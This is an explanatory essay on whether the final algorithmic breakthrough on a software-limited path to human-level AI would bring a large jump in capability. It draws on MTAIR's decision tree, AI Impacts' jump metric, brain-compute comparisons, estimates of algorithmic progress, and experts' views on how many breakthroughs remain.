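# Software-limited paths to human-level AI: would the last algorithmic breakthrough bring a large jump in capability?

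## What is a software-limited path, and what counts as a large jump?

Human-level artificial intelligence requires enough computing power and software that turns that power into general ability. If the computing power comes first, human-level AI has to wait until somebody finds the missing software idea. That idea could lift systems from far below human ability to human ability in one step, or it could slightly improve systems that already did most human work. Which to expect depends on the structure of the problem, and researchers have disagreed about it for more than a decade.

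### The basic terms

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, at least as well as they do. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) defines HLMI more fully as machines that can, alone or together, perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or quickly learn to. The paper is by the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), a group that maps disagreements about advanced AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a series of surveys of AI researchers that used a stricter definition, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet MTAIR's definition years before it met the stricter one.

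An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows step by step. In modern AI, the central one is the training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well on its training data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts better data, code and research processes among software advances, along with better algorithms. Hardware advances raise the quality or quantity of computing equipment.

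Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, it was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate follows from a projection that Google DeepMind researchers cite, in which a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Running a trained model also takes computing power, but far less for any one copy. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds a third use of computing power, which is searching for a design worth training. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a near-synonym of human-level AI.) People usually assume that the search takes much more computing power than the training, and the training much more than the running.

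### Which ingredient arrives last?

A path to human-level AI is software-limited if big enough computers exist before researchers find the last algorithms or training methods they need. On a hardware-limited path, researchers already know the algorithms, and human-level AI arrives when some developer can afford a big enough computer.

The term "software-limited" appears in the title of a conference paper by Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which answers an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made from hardware trends. They argued that computers would cheaply exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, that the software would probably follow within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. The weak step is the claim that software would soon follow hardware.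 Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected a serial bottleneck, because ideas are rare, experiments take time, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

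Those figures predate the deep-learning systems of the past decade, so they cannot show which ingredient is scarce today, but they do show why it matters whether hardware or software comes last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level system will need nearly all the capacity of the largest computer its makers can afford. If software comes last, computing power may have kept growing in the meantime, leaving some to spare (a hardware overhang).

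The division is less clear in practice. MTAIR points out that a new method can often reduce the computing power a task needs, and that more computing power can often substitute for a method nobody has found. There may also be several sets of ideas that would each be enough to reach human-level AI. "Software-limited" therefore describes the path developers actually take, even if enough extra computing power could have made up for the missing idea.

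### How large is a large jump?

MTAIR defines a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden rise in AI capabilities, much faster than a projection of the earlier trend. Unlike a mathematical discontinuity, it doesn't require a literal break in the curve. This definition is enough for sorting scenarios, but it sets no numerical threshold.

AI Impacts puts a number on the idea by converting a gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

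size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has a jump of zero years.

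The answer depends on how one draws the earlier trend, which AI Impacts leaves to the researcher's judgement. The example assumes linear growth of two units a year. If the technology had instead grown by a constant one third of one percent a year, the step to 800 would equal about 81 years of progress. The choice can matter far more where the data are sparse or noisy, so AI Impacts reserves the label "robust" for jumps that clearly depart from an established trend.

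Computer chess shows that jumps can be hard to measure even with good records. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, on which a higher number predicts more wins. In 2018 AI Impacts used these ratings to illustrate a discontinuity, a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its fuller case study, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), dated the jump to 2008, put its size at four years, and found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Part of the gain also came from hardware, because the association had moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded huge gains around then, so the new program was a real advance, though a smaller one than the Swedish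 ratings suggest.

Chess programs had already passed the best human player before the jump. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program's rating overtook the best human rating in 2006, by 2902 to Garry Kasparov's 2851. Crossing the human level and jumping above trend can therefore happen separately.

Unlike chess skill, general capability has no agreed scale, and MTAIR acknowledges that its model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. This can hide a jump. In an example from MTAIR's researchers, scaling up a future language model might raise its accuracy on a test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly as the trend predicts. If the larger model could plan over a year and the smaller one only over a day, its economic value might still leap. Anyone who reports a jump, or the absence of one, therefore has to specify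 which quantity they mean.

### A jump, fast progress and an intelligence explosion

Progress can be fast without a jump. If a capability doubles every year for ten years, it ends up about a thousand times higher, but every point still lies on the curve extrapolated from earlier points, so the jump is zero by AI Impacts' measure. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years in a similar way, as "rapid but largely steady".

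An intelligence explosion is a separate concept, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Good argued that since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Each system helps to build a better successor, which then does the same.

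In the standard model that Ord examines, capability *A* rises at the rate *kA^r*. When *r* = 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. When *r* is greater than 1, growth is explosive. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the model *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects something to stop any real process first. Neither curve contains a jump. AI Impacts argues that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, although it could come to look like one from outside.

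Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* measures jumps against the inputs to AI progress (computing power, research effort and data) and makes no assumption about the pace in calendar time. If millions of AI researchers suddenly joined the work, capabilities might rise sharply within months and still be on trend for the research effort involved. A single idea that took AI from mediocre to human-level, with no matching rise in effort or computing power, would be a jump relative to both calendar time and inputs.

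A jump and an explosion have different causes, so a path could have both, neither, or only one. MTAIR sorts well-known positions this way, but warns that this is its own reading of people's public statements. It lists the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting both, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an explosion without a jump, and the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither. Hanson does still expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. In MTAIR's model, an explosion can also come after a period of slower growth following the arrival of HLMI, rather than starting immediately.

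### MTAIR's decision tree

MTAIR built its model as a network of linked questions in a computer program. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the aim is to lay out the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how they relate to one another. The part about a jump to HLMI works as a short decision tree.

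1. **Does hardware or software arrive last?** If hardware does, a jump depends on whether a system with slightly too little computing power would be much less capable than HLMI. If software does, go to the next question.
2. **Is the last piece of software a missing gear?** A missing gear is a part that makes up a small share of the remaining work but without which the rest performs poorly. MTAIR's likely example is a computer emulation of a whole brain, which might be of little use when 99% complete. If the last piece is a missing gear, expect a large jump. If not, go on.
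3. **How many breakthroughs remain?** If there are few, the last one covers much of the distance and the jump is large. If there are many, the last one is a small improvement on systems that were already nearly as useful.

The third question rests on MTAIR's explicit assumption that the remaining breakthroughs are all roughly the same size. For example, if human level were 100 and today's systems were at 20, two equal breakthroughs would each add 40 points, and the last would take AI from 60 to 100. With forty, each would add two points, and the last would take AI from 98 to 100. If breakthroughs differ greatly in size, the number remaining is a much weaker guide to the size of the last jump, because the last of forty could still be a large one. MTAIR has only provisional ranges for "few" and "many", and no settled definition of a breakthrough.

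A software-limited path can lead to a large jump in two ways. The last step may be large because the whole remaining problem consists of a few big steps, or it may be a small piece of work that everything else depends on. In the first case, researchers still have a big idea to find before the jump, while in the second they may have finished nearly all the work even though their systems still perform poorly. Weak performance would then be an unreliable guide to how close they were.

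### Why the size of the last step matters

A large jump matters partly because it would reduce warning time. Google DeepMind's researchers base their safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities will not jump relative to inputs. If that holds, developers can test each safeguard on systems slightly weaker than the ones they worry about, find what fails, and prepare for abilities they can foresee. Less predictable gains require wider safety margins, and past some point adequate protection becomes unaffordable. The plans can tolerate surprises that are rare, moderate in size and confined to a narrow skill, but a leap from far below human level to human level across most cognitive work would be large and broad.

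A jump would also affect how many projects are in the lead. If progress is smooth, several developers may reach human-level AI within a short time of one another. If it comes in a leap, one project will presumably make the leap first, so MTAIR's model starts with a single leader in that case. AI Impacts, which doubts that a large jump is likely, points out that two worrying scenarios arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and a single critical moment of deployment. The effort worth spending on these scenarios therefore depends on how probable such a discontinuity is. However, high fixed costs could leave only a few projects in the race even without a jump, and a leader may not stay ahead for long if rivals can easily copy its methods.

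## Is software or hardware the limit today?

Several kinds of measurement give conflicting evidence about whether AI is on a software-limited path today. The best-known argument for a software limit compares the largest training runs with the human brain.

### The comparison with the brain

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. He also scaled up from parts of the visual system that artificial networks can already imitate, and used the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough,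 and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required.

Those rates are for running a brain-like system, not for training one. The usual way to estimate the computation needed for training is to treat a person's first 30 years as the training run. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

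| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compute, compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of plausible range) | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of plausible range) | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10% chance that more is needed) | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth |

The Grok 4 figure dates from 2025 and probably understates the current maximum, although Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. That month OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run's total compute also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run, so it can't be calculated from the chip count alone. A forum post, *Model size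 scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one leading model of 2026.

The argument for a software limit is that if 10²⁴ operations can turn a newborn into a skilled adult, and developers have used hundreds of times as many to train a model that still can't do most human work, the software must be using those operations inefficiently. Better software would fix that, and more hardware might not be necessary.

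In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI's staff gave six models real tasks from their own work, and none met the standard the staff set for employees. Some people at the leading companies would dispute that current models fall short. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is a bigger source of doubt. Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and he assumes ample memory and fast enough connections between chips. Even so, Grok 4's training compute exceeds the brain's 30-year total unless the brain needs more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 500 times Carlsmith's central figure.

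### Should evolution's search count?

Evolution shaped the wiring, drives and ways of learning that a newborn's brain starts with, so 30 years of experience may be only the last stage of its training. If, for illustration, evolution's search consisted of a million human-like brains living at any one time for a million years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, it would have taken about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, or 60 million times Grok 4's total. If developing human-level AI required a search of that size, today's computers would be far too small.

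Developers might have to repeat very little of evolution's search. Evolution selects for reproduction, not intelligence, and it gets feedback from whole lives, while an engineer can work out why a design failed and change one part of it. Most of a brain's computation during its life serves the animal and contributes nothing to the search for better brains. But nobody has shown that researchers can find by reasoning what evolution found by trying an immense number of variants.

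AI Impacts distinguishes the computing power needed to search for a design from the computing power needed to train it. If the search has to be very large, human-level AI would have to wait for hardware big enough to run it, but the resulting design might train on a small fraction of that hardware, or on a computer that already exists. Evolution's search is therefore a stronger reason to expect the missing software to be hard to find than to expect the finished system to need a bigger computer.

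### The evidence for hardware

The brain comparison suggests that current methods waste computing power. They may nevertheless keep improving as they get more of it, and the record of language models suggests that they have. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

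log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for 90%. The period effect captures improvements that developers in general shared by a given date. The developer effect captures a company's own methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is what is specific to a single model.

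Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. After controlling for compute and developer, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last of the three periods than for models from the first. Shared algorithmic progress therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)).

Over the same time, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The top score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The extra compute alone would be expected to add 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and company methods add 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracts 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, and that progress could slow significantly if compute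 growth slows.

Both the start and end points of the 5,000-fold figure are questionable. GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect, and at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP it is eight times what Epoch AI gives for the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, growth was closer to 600-fold. Llama 2 70B is also a low starting point, because the stronger GPT-4 came out in the same period and used about 25 times as much compute. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew only about 25-fold, which is still more than 7.5-fold but by a much smaller margin. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates, compute was still the main source of gains at the frontier.

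The estimate of shared progress also puts the whole 7.5-fold gain between the first period and the second, with no further gain in the third. Software probably didn't stop improving in mid-2024, so the estimate is best treated as rough.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only non-reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute that reasoning models use to work through intermediate steps before answering. When they added the ten reasoning models they had set aside, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but still mattered most. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on the institute's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The finding that scale dominates is therefore based on the type of model that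 has been improving more slowly.

Competition between countries gives a rough independent check. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, in the newsletter Transformer, puts the United States' advantage over China at about tenfold in computing power and about seven months in AI capabilities. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that his company's problem is a lack of advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold advantage should give a lead of about 17 months. Chinese developers seem to close more than half of that gap in other ways, including by learning from American models. This comparison is weak evidence, because a country's stock of chips is only a loose guide to the size of its training runs.

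All of this evidence concerns the gains that more compute has produced so far. A regression on exam scores between 30% and 85% doesn't show whether scaling the same methods further would produce the abilities that are still missing.

### How fast is software improving?

Software looks far more important when researchers track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the minimum compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

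Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a yearly rate. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with a proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

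That answer is very sensitive to *k*. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models. Across all three generations, the uncertainty range is from no gain to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, got a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. It fits a line through these records at each level to estimate the rate of progress. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement was about 60-fold.

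Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all the estimates for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Average gain shared across developers | About 3.5× (7.5× over some 20 months) |
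| Ho and colleagues | Gain among frontier models, including companies' own methods | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including later stages that most estimates miss | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Fall in the least compute needed to match an earlier level | 16× to 60× |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Mertens and colleagues separate progress shared across companies from the effects of each company's own methods and of differences between individual models. Even within one company, an efficient model could get 41 times as much out of its compute as an inefficient one. MIRI tracks record-holding models, which combine all these advantages, so its rate of progress is bound to be higher.

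Developers who are catching up can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Analysts usually count only the small model's training compute, so the saving looks like better software even though the larger model had to be trained first. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no larger model to copy. Followers can therefore catch up quickly even if software progress at the frontier is much slower.

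The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that, taken literally, this implies training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹² (about 240 million) a year. He also reports a criticism that one of his own papers assumed all companies have equally good software at any given time. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

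These uncertainties are too wide to tell whether software has been improving faster than training compute has been growing. It has if Ho's guess is right, but it has been improving more slowly if the true rate is threefold, as an earlier paper of his estimated.

### When an idea works only with more compute

The sixfold estimate assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true of many improvements. The compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent innovation grows with training compute, so the innovation can look useless on a small computer and decisive on a large one.

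Ho's examples are training on people's ratings of answers and training models to reason. Both would plausibly have been wasted on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but they became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. People could have had these ideas much earlier without being able to tell that they worked.

A path to human-level AI doesn't fit neatly under either "software-limited" or "hardware-limited" if a jump in capability depends on both a new method and a larger computer. For example, someone might invent a method that does nothing below 10²⁵ FLOP and a great deal above it, five years before a computer of that size exists. Capability would leap when the computer arrived, so hardware would have come last, yet the same computer running the old method would have achieved little. Someone running a regression would tend to attribute the leap to compute, since that is what changed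 at the time, while a historian of the field might credit the inventor.

Even when a company has enough hardware to train the right system, hardware can also limit how quickly its researchers discover that system. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so developers need big experiments to tell which ones are worth keeping. OpenAI's use of compute is consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development, including experiments, probably used more. The article puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

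The scarce input can also change within a few years. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and developers could use that capacity for AI once they had a reason to. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes that capacity as untapped potential that demand for AI has since begun to use up.

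### What would show that software is the limit?

The clearest sign that software is the limit would be capability that stalls while compute grows. If several developers each trained models with ten times as much compute, using the best methods they knew, and saw almost no improvement, then hardware would not be the limit. The benchmarks would need room for higher scores, and the developers would need enough good training data, since a lack of either could also cause a stall.

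GPT-4.5 is the closest example of progress stalling despite extra compute. The newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, recalls that many people found it disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. But on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the previous year, and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. Extra compute still helped, but less than a change of method did, since the small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16.

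GPT-5 then reached 2.65 with a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's. This rise in capability without more training compute shows that hardware was not limiting that step. It also shows that useful software was within reach, which would be unexpected if the field were waiting for a missing idea.

Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about the same rate since late 2024, with no sign of a general stall, so the evidence doesn't yet establish that software is the limit. But a broad index could keep rising even if one necessary ability had stalled, because gains in other abilities would raise the total. A better test would be whether each larger training run improves performance on the kinds of work that current models still fail at.

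Outsiders can't run that test well now, because they rarely know how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels its entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI recently released a history of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. If OpenAI also published the training compute for those models, others could check whether each tenfold increase in compute still lowers perplexity as much as the previous one did.

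## How many breakthroughs remain, and how large would the last one be?

For cases where software limits progress to human-level AI and there is no missing gear, MTAIR infers the size of the last jump in capability from the number of breakthroughs that remain. That number is hard to estimate, and it may not reliably indicate how large the jump would be.

### MTAIR's rule

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the remaining breakthroughs as roughly equal in size, so if *n* breakthroughs remain and the distance from today's AI to HLMI is *D*, each covers about *D* ÷ *n*.

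MTAIR plans to define "few" and "many" by comparison with AI's past. It suggests that AI has had three major paradigms: knowledge engineering, where people write facts and rules by hand; deep search, where a program explores huge numbers of possible moves; and deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks. It guesses that there have been perhaps ten times as many "decently-sized breakthroughs", such as the transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's large language models. In the "intermediate" case, about as many breakthroughs remain as have happened so far, or somewhat more.

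| MTAIR's case | New paradigms needed | New breakthroughs needed | Size of the last step, if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 | 11% to 100% of the distance (no step at all if the number is zero) |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 | 1% to 10% |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | Less than 1% |

The last column is simple division. The two middle columns can conflict because MTAIR estimates that a paradigm comes with about ten breakthroughs. If human-level AI needs one new paradigm, it falls under "few" in the first of these columns and "intermediate" in the second, and the last step could be anywhere from a tenth of the distance to all of it.

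### What if the steps are unequal?

It would be a coincidence if the remaining breakthroughs were all the same size. A simple calculation, which is not part of MTAIR's model, shows what happens if they aren't. Draw the remaining distance as a line and cut it at *n* − 1 random points, leaving *n* steps. The last step covers more than half the line only if every cut falls in the first half. Each cut has a one-in-two chance of falling there, so:

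chance that the last step covers more than half = (1/2)^(*n* − 1)

| Breakthroughs remaining | Average size of the last step | Chance that it covers more than half | Same chance, if the largest step always comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |

The last step is the same size on average as under MTAIR's rule, but it can now be much larger or smaller. With three breakthroughs left, the last has a one-in-four chance of covering more than half the distance.

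The final column shows why the order matters. If researchers solve the easy problems first and the hard ones bring the largest gains, the largest step comes last. Since only one step can cover more than half the distance, the last step is then *n* times as likely to be that large. But researchers may instead pursue the most valuable ideas first. The last step would then be the smallest, and it could not cover more than half the distance unless it was the only one left.

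Random cuts also rarely produce a few huge steps among many tiny ones, a pattern that real research might follow. Suppose forty breakthroughs remain, two of them cover 40% of the distance each, and the other 38 share the remaining 20%. If they arrive in random order, the chance that one of the two large ones comes last is one in twenty. With random cuts, the chance that the last of forty steps covers at least 40% is about two in a billion. A long list of unsolved problems is therefore reassuring only if none of them is exceptionally large, and the measured sizes of past innovations are the best guide to how often exceptionally large ones occur.

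### Who expects how many?

MTAIR quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who named four areas that need conceptual breakthroughs: understanding language or common sense; cumulative learning, which he compares to how human culture accumulates; discovering hierarchy; and managing mental activity, which includes deciding what to think about next. MTAIR's article dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and language now looks like much less of an obstacle than the other three.

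Yudkowsky gave a lower estimate in a 2023 TED talk, guessing that superintelligence would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Superintelligence is beyond human level, so by his guess human-level AI would need at most two such breakthroughs.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were continual learning (a model that keeps learning after its release), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He did not rule out that scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but said that if pressed he would bet against it. He was sure that large models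 like today's will be a key component of human-level AI, but not whether they will be the only one.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), describes one central gap but doesn't say how many breakthroughs remain. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He expects that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. According to the Israeli news site CTech, he believes the solution is to discover a fundamental principle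 of machine learning, which makes him the clearest example of someone who expects a single idea to matter a great deal.

Sutskever's company, SSI, may already have tested such an idea. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that SSI had a model which updates its own internal numbers while it reads a document. The speculation was based on a social media post and the opinions of unnamed experts. Such a model would address the continual-learning problem on Hassabis's list.

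Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the field needs a different foundation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his plan as two related bets, one on world models and one on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. World models learn from video and other observations how one event leads to another. LeCun's design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and discards detail, whereas a language model predicts each word. A system that combined world models with reinforcement learning could test actions in its world model before taking them, and could break a distant goal into smaller and smaller steps. A robot running an early version moved objects it had never seen, but for now the approach works only on fairly short and specific tasks.

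Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also thinks language models leave out most of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that they represent about a quarter of it. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but he calls this problem "totally curable" with methods he has helped develop.

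Others think no new breakthrough may be necessary. Transformer's article acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models may reach human-level AI before any alternative is ready. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that if trends continue, AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year, but also might not. However, a continuing trend may itself depend on breakthroughs. The trend that people now extrapolate includes reasoning models, which were a new method in 2024.

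Investors are backing both views, though in very different amounts. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) puts spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, on AI infrastructure and related projects at about $205 billion in 2026. This difference is little evidence of which view is right, since Alphabet's computers also serve paying customers and would be useful for testing new ideas. It does show that a missing idea, if found, could quickly attract a great deal of computing power.

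### What evidence bears on the number?

MTAIR uses four considerations to estimate how many breakthroughs remain. The first is the type of HLMI. If ordinary progress in deep learning is enough, few breakthroughs should be necessary, but emulating a whole human brain would probably take more. Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is about the type of HLMI, since Hassabis expects to add to the present kind of model and LeCun expects to build most of the system on another design.

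MTAIR also considers how hard it is to make a system slightly more intelligent when it is already near human level. The harder each improvement is, the more separate breakthroughs the last stretch is likely to need. Improvements may be getting harder even though Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily since late 2024, because developers have been using much more computing power each year and may have needed it to keep up that pace.

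The third consideration is what MTAIR calls the hard paths hypothesis, that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence, so developers would have to work out the right features of a training environment one after another. Sutskever's account of current practice gives this some support. He has heard that companies employ whole teams to produce new reinforcement learning environments, and he suspects that the teams take inspiration from the tests they want their models to score well on. He thinks this may help explain why the models do better on tests than in real work. The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, counts against the hypothesis. It has produced broad knowledge without a specially designed environment for each subject, and Sutskever says developers don't have to think hard about which text to include.

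MTAIR's last consideration is that if human-level AI is close, few breakthroughs probably remain, because there is little time for many. In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, but by October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His list of unsolved problems had changed much less. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in April he was still naming continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. It also reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

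The argument from timelines has two weaknesses. It can be circular, since a person may expect human-level AI soon because they already believe that few breakthroughs remain. It also assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at roughly the past rate. If AI systems speed up research, as Hassabis's successor Koray Kavukcuoglu says they are already doing at Google DeepMind, twenty breakthroughs could fit into three years.

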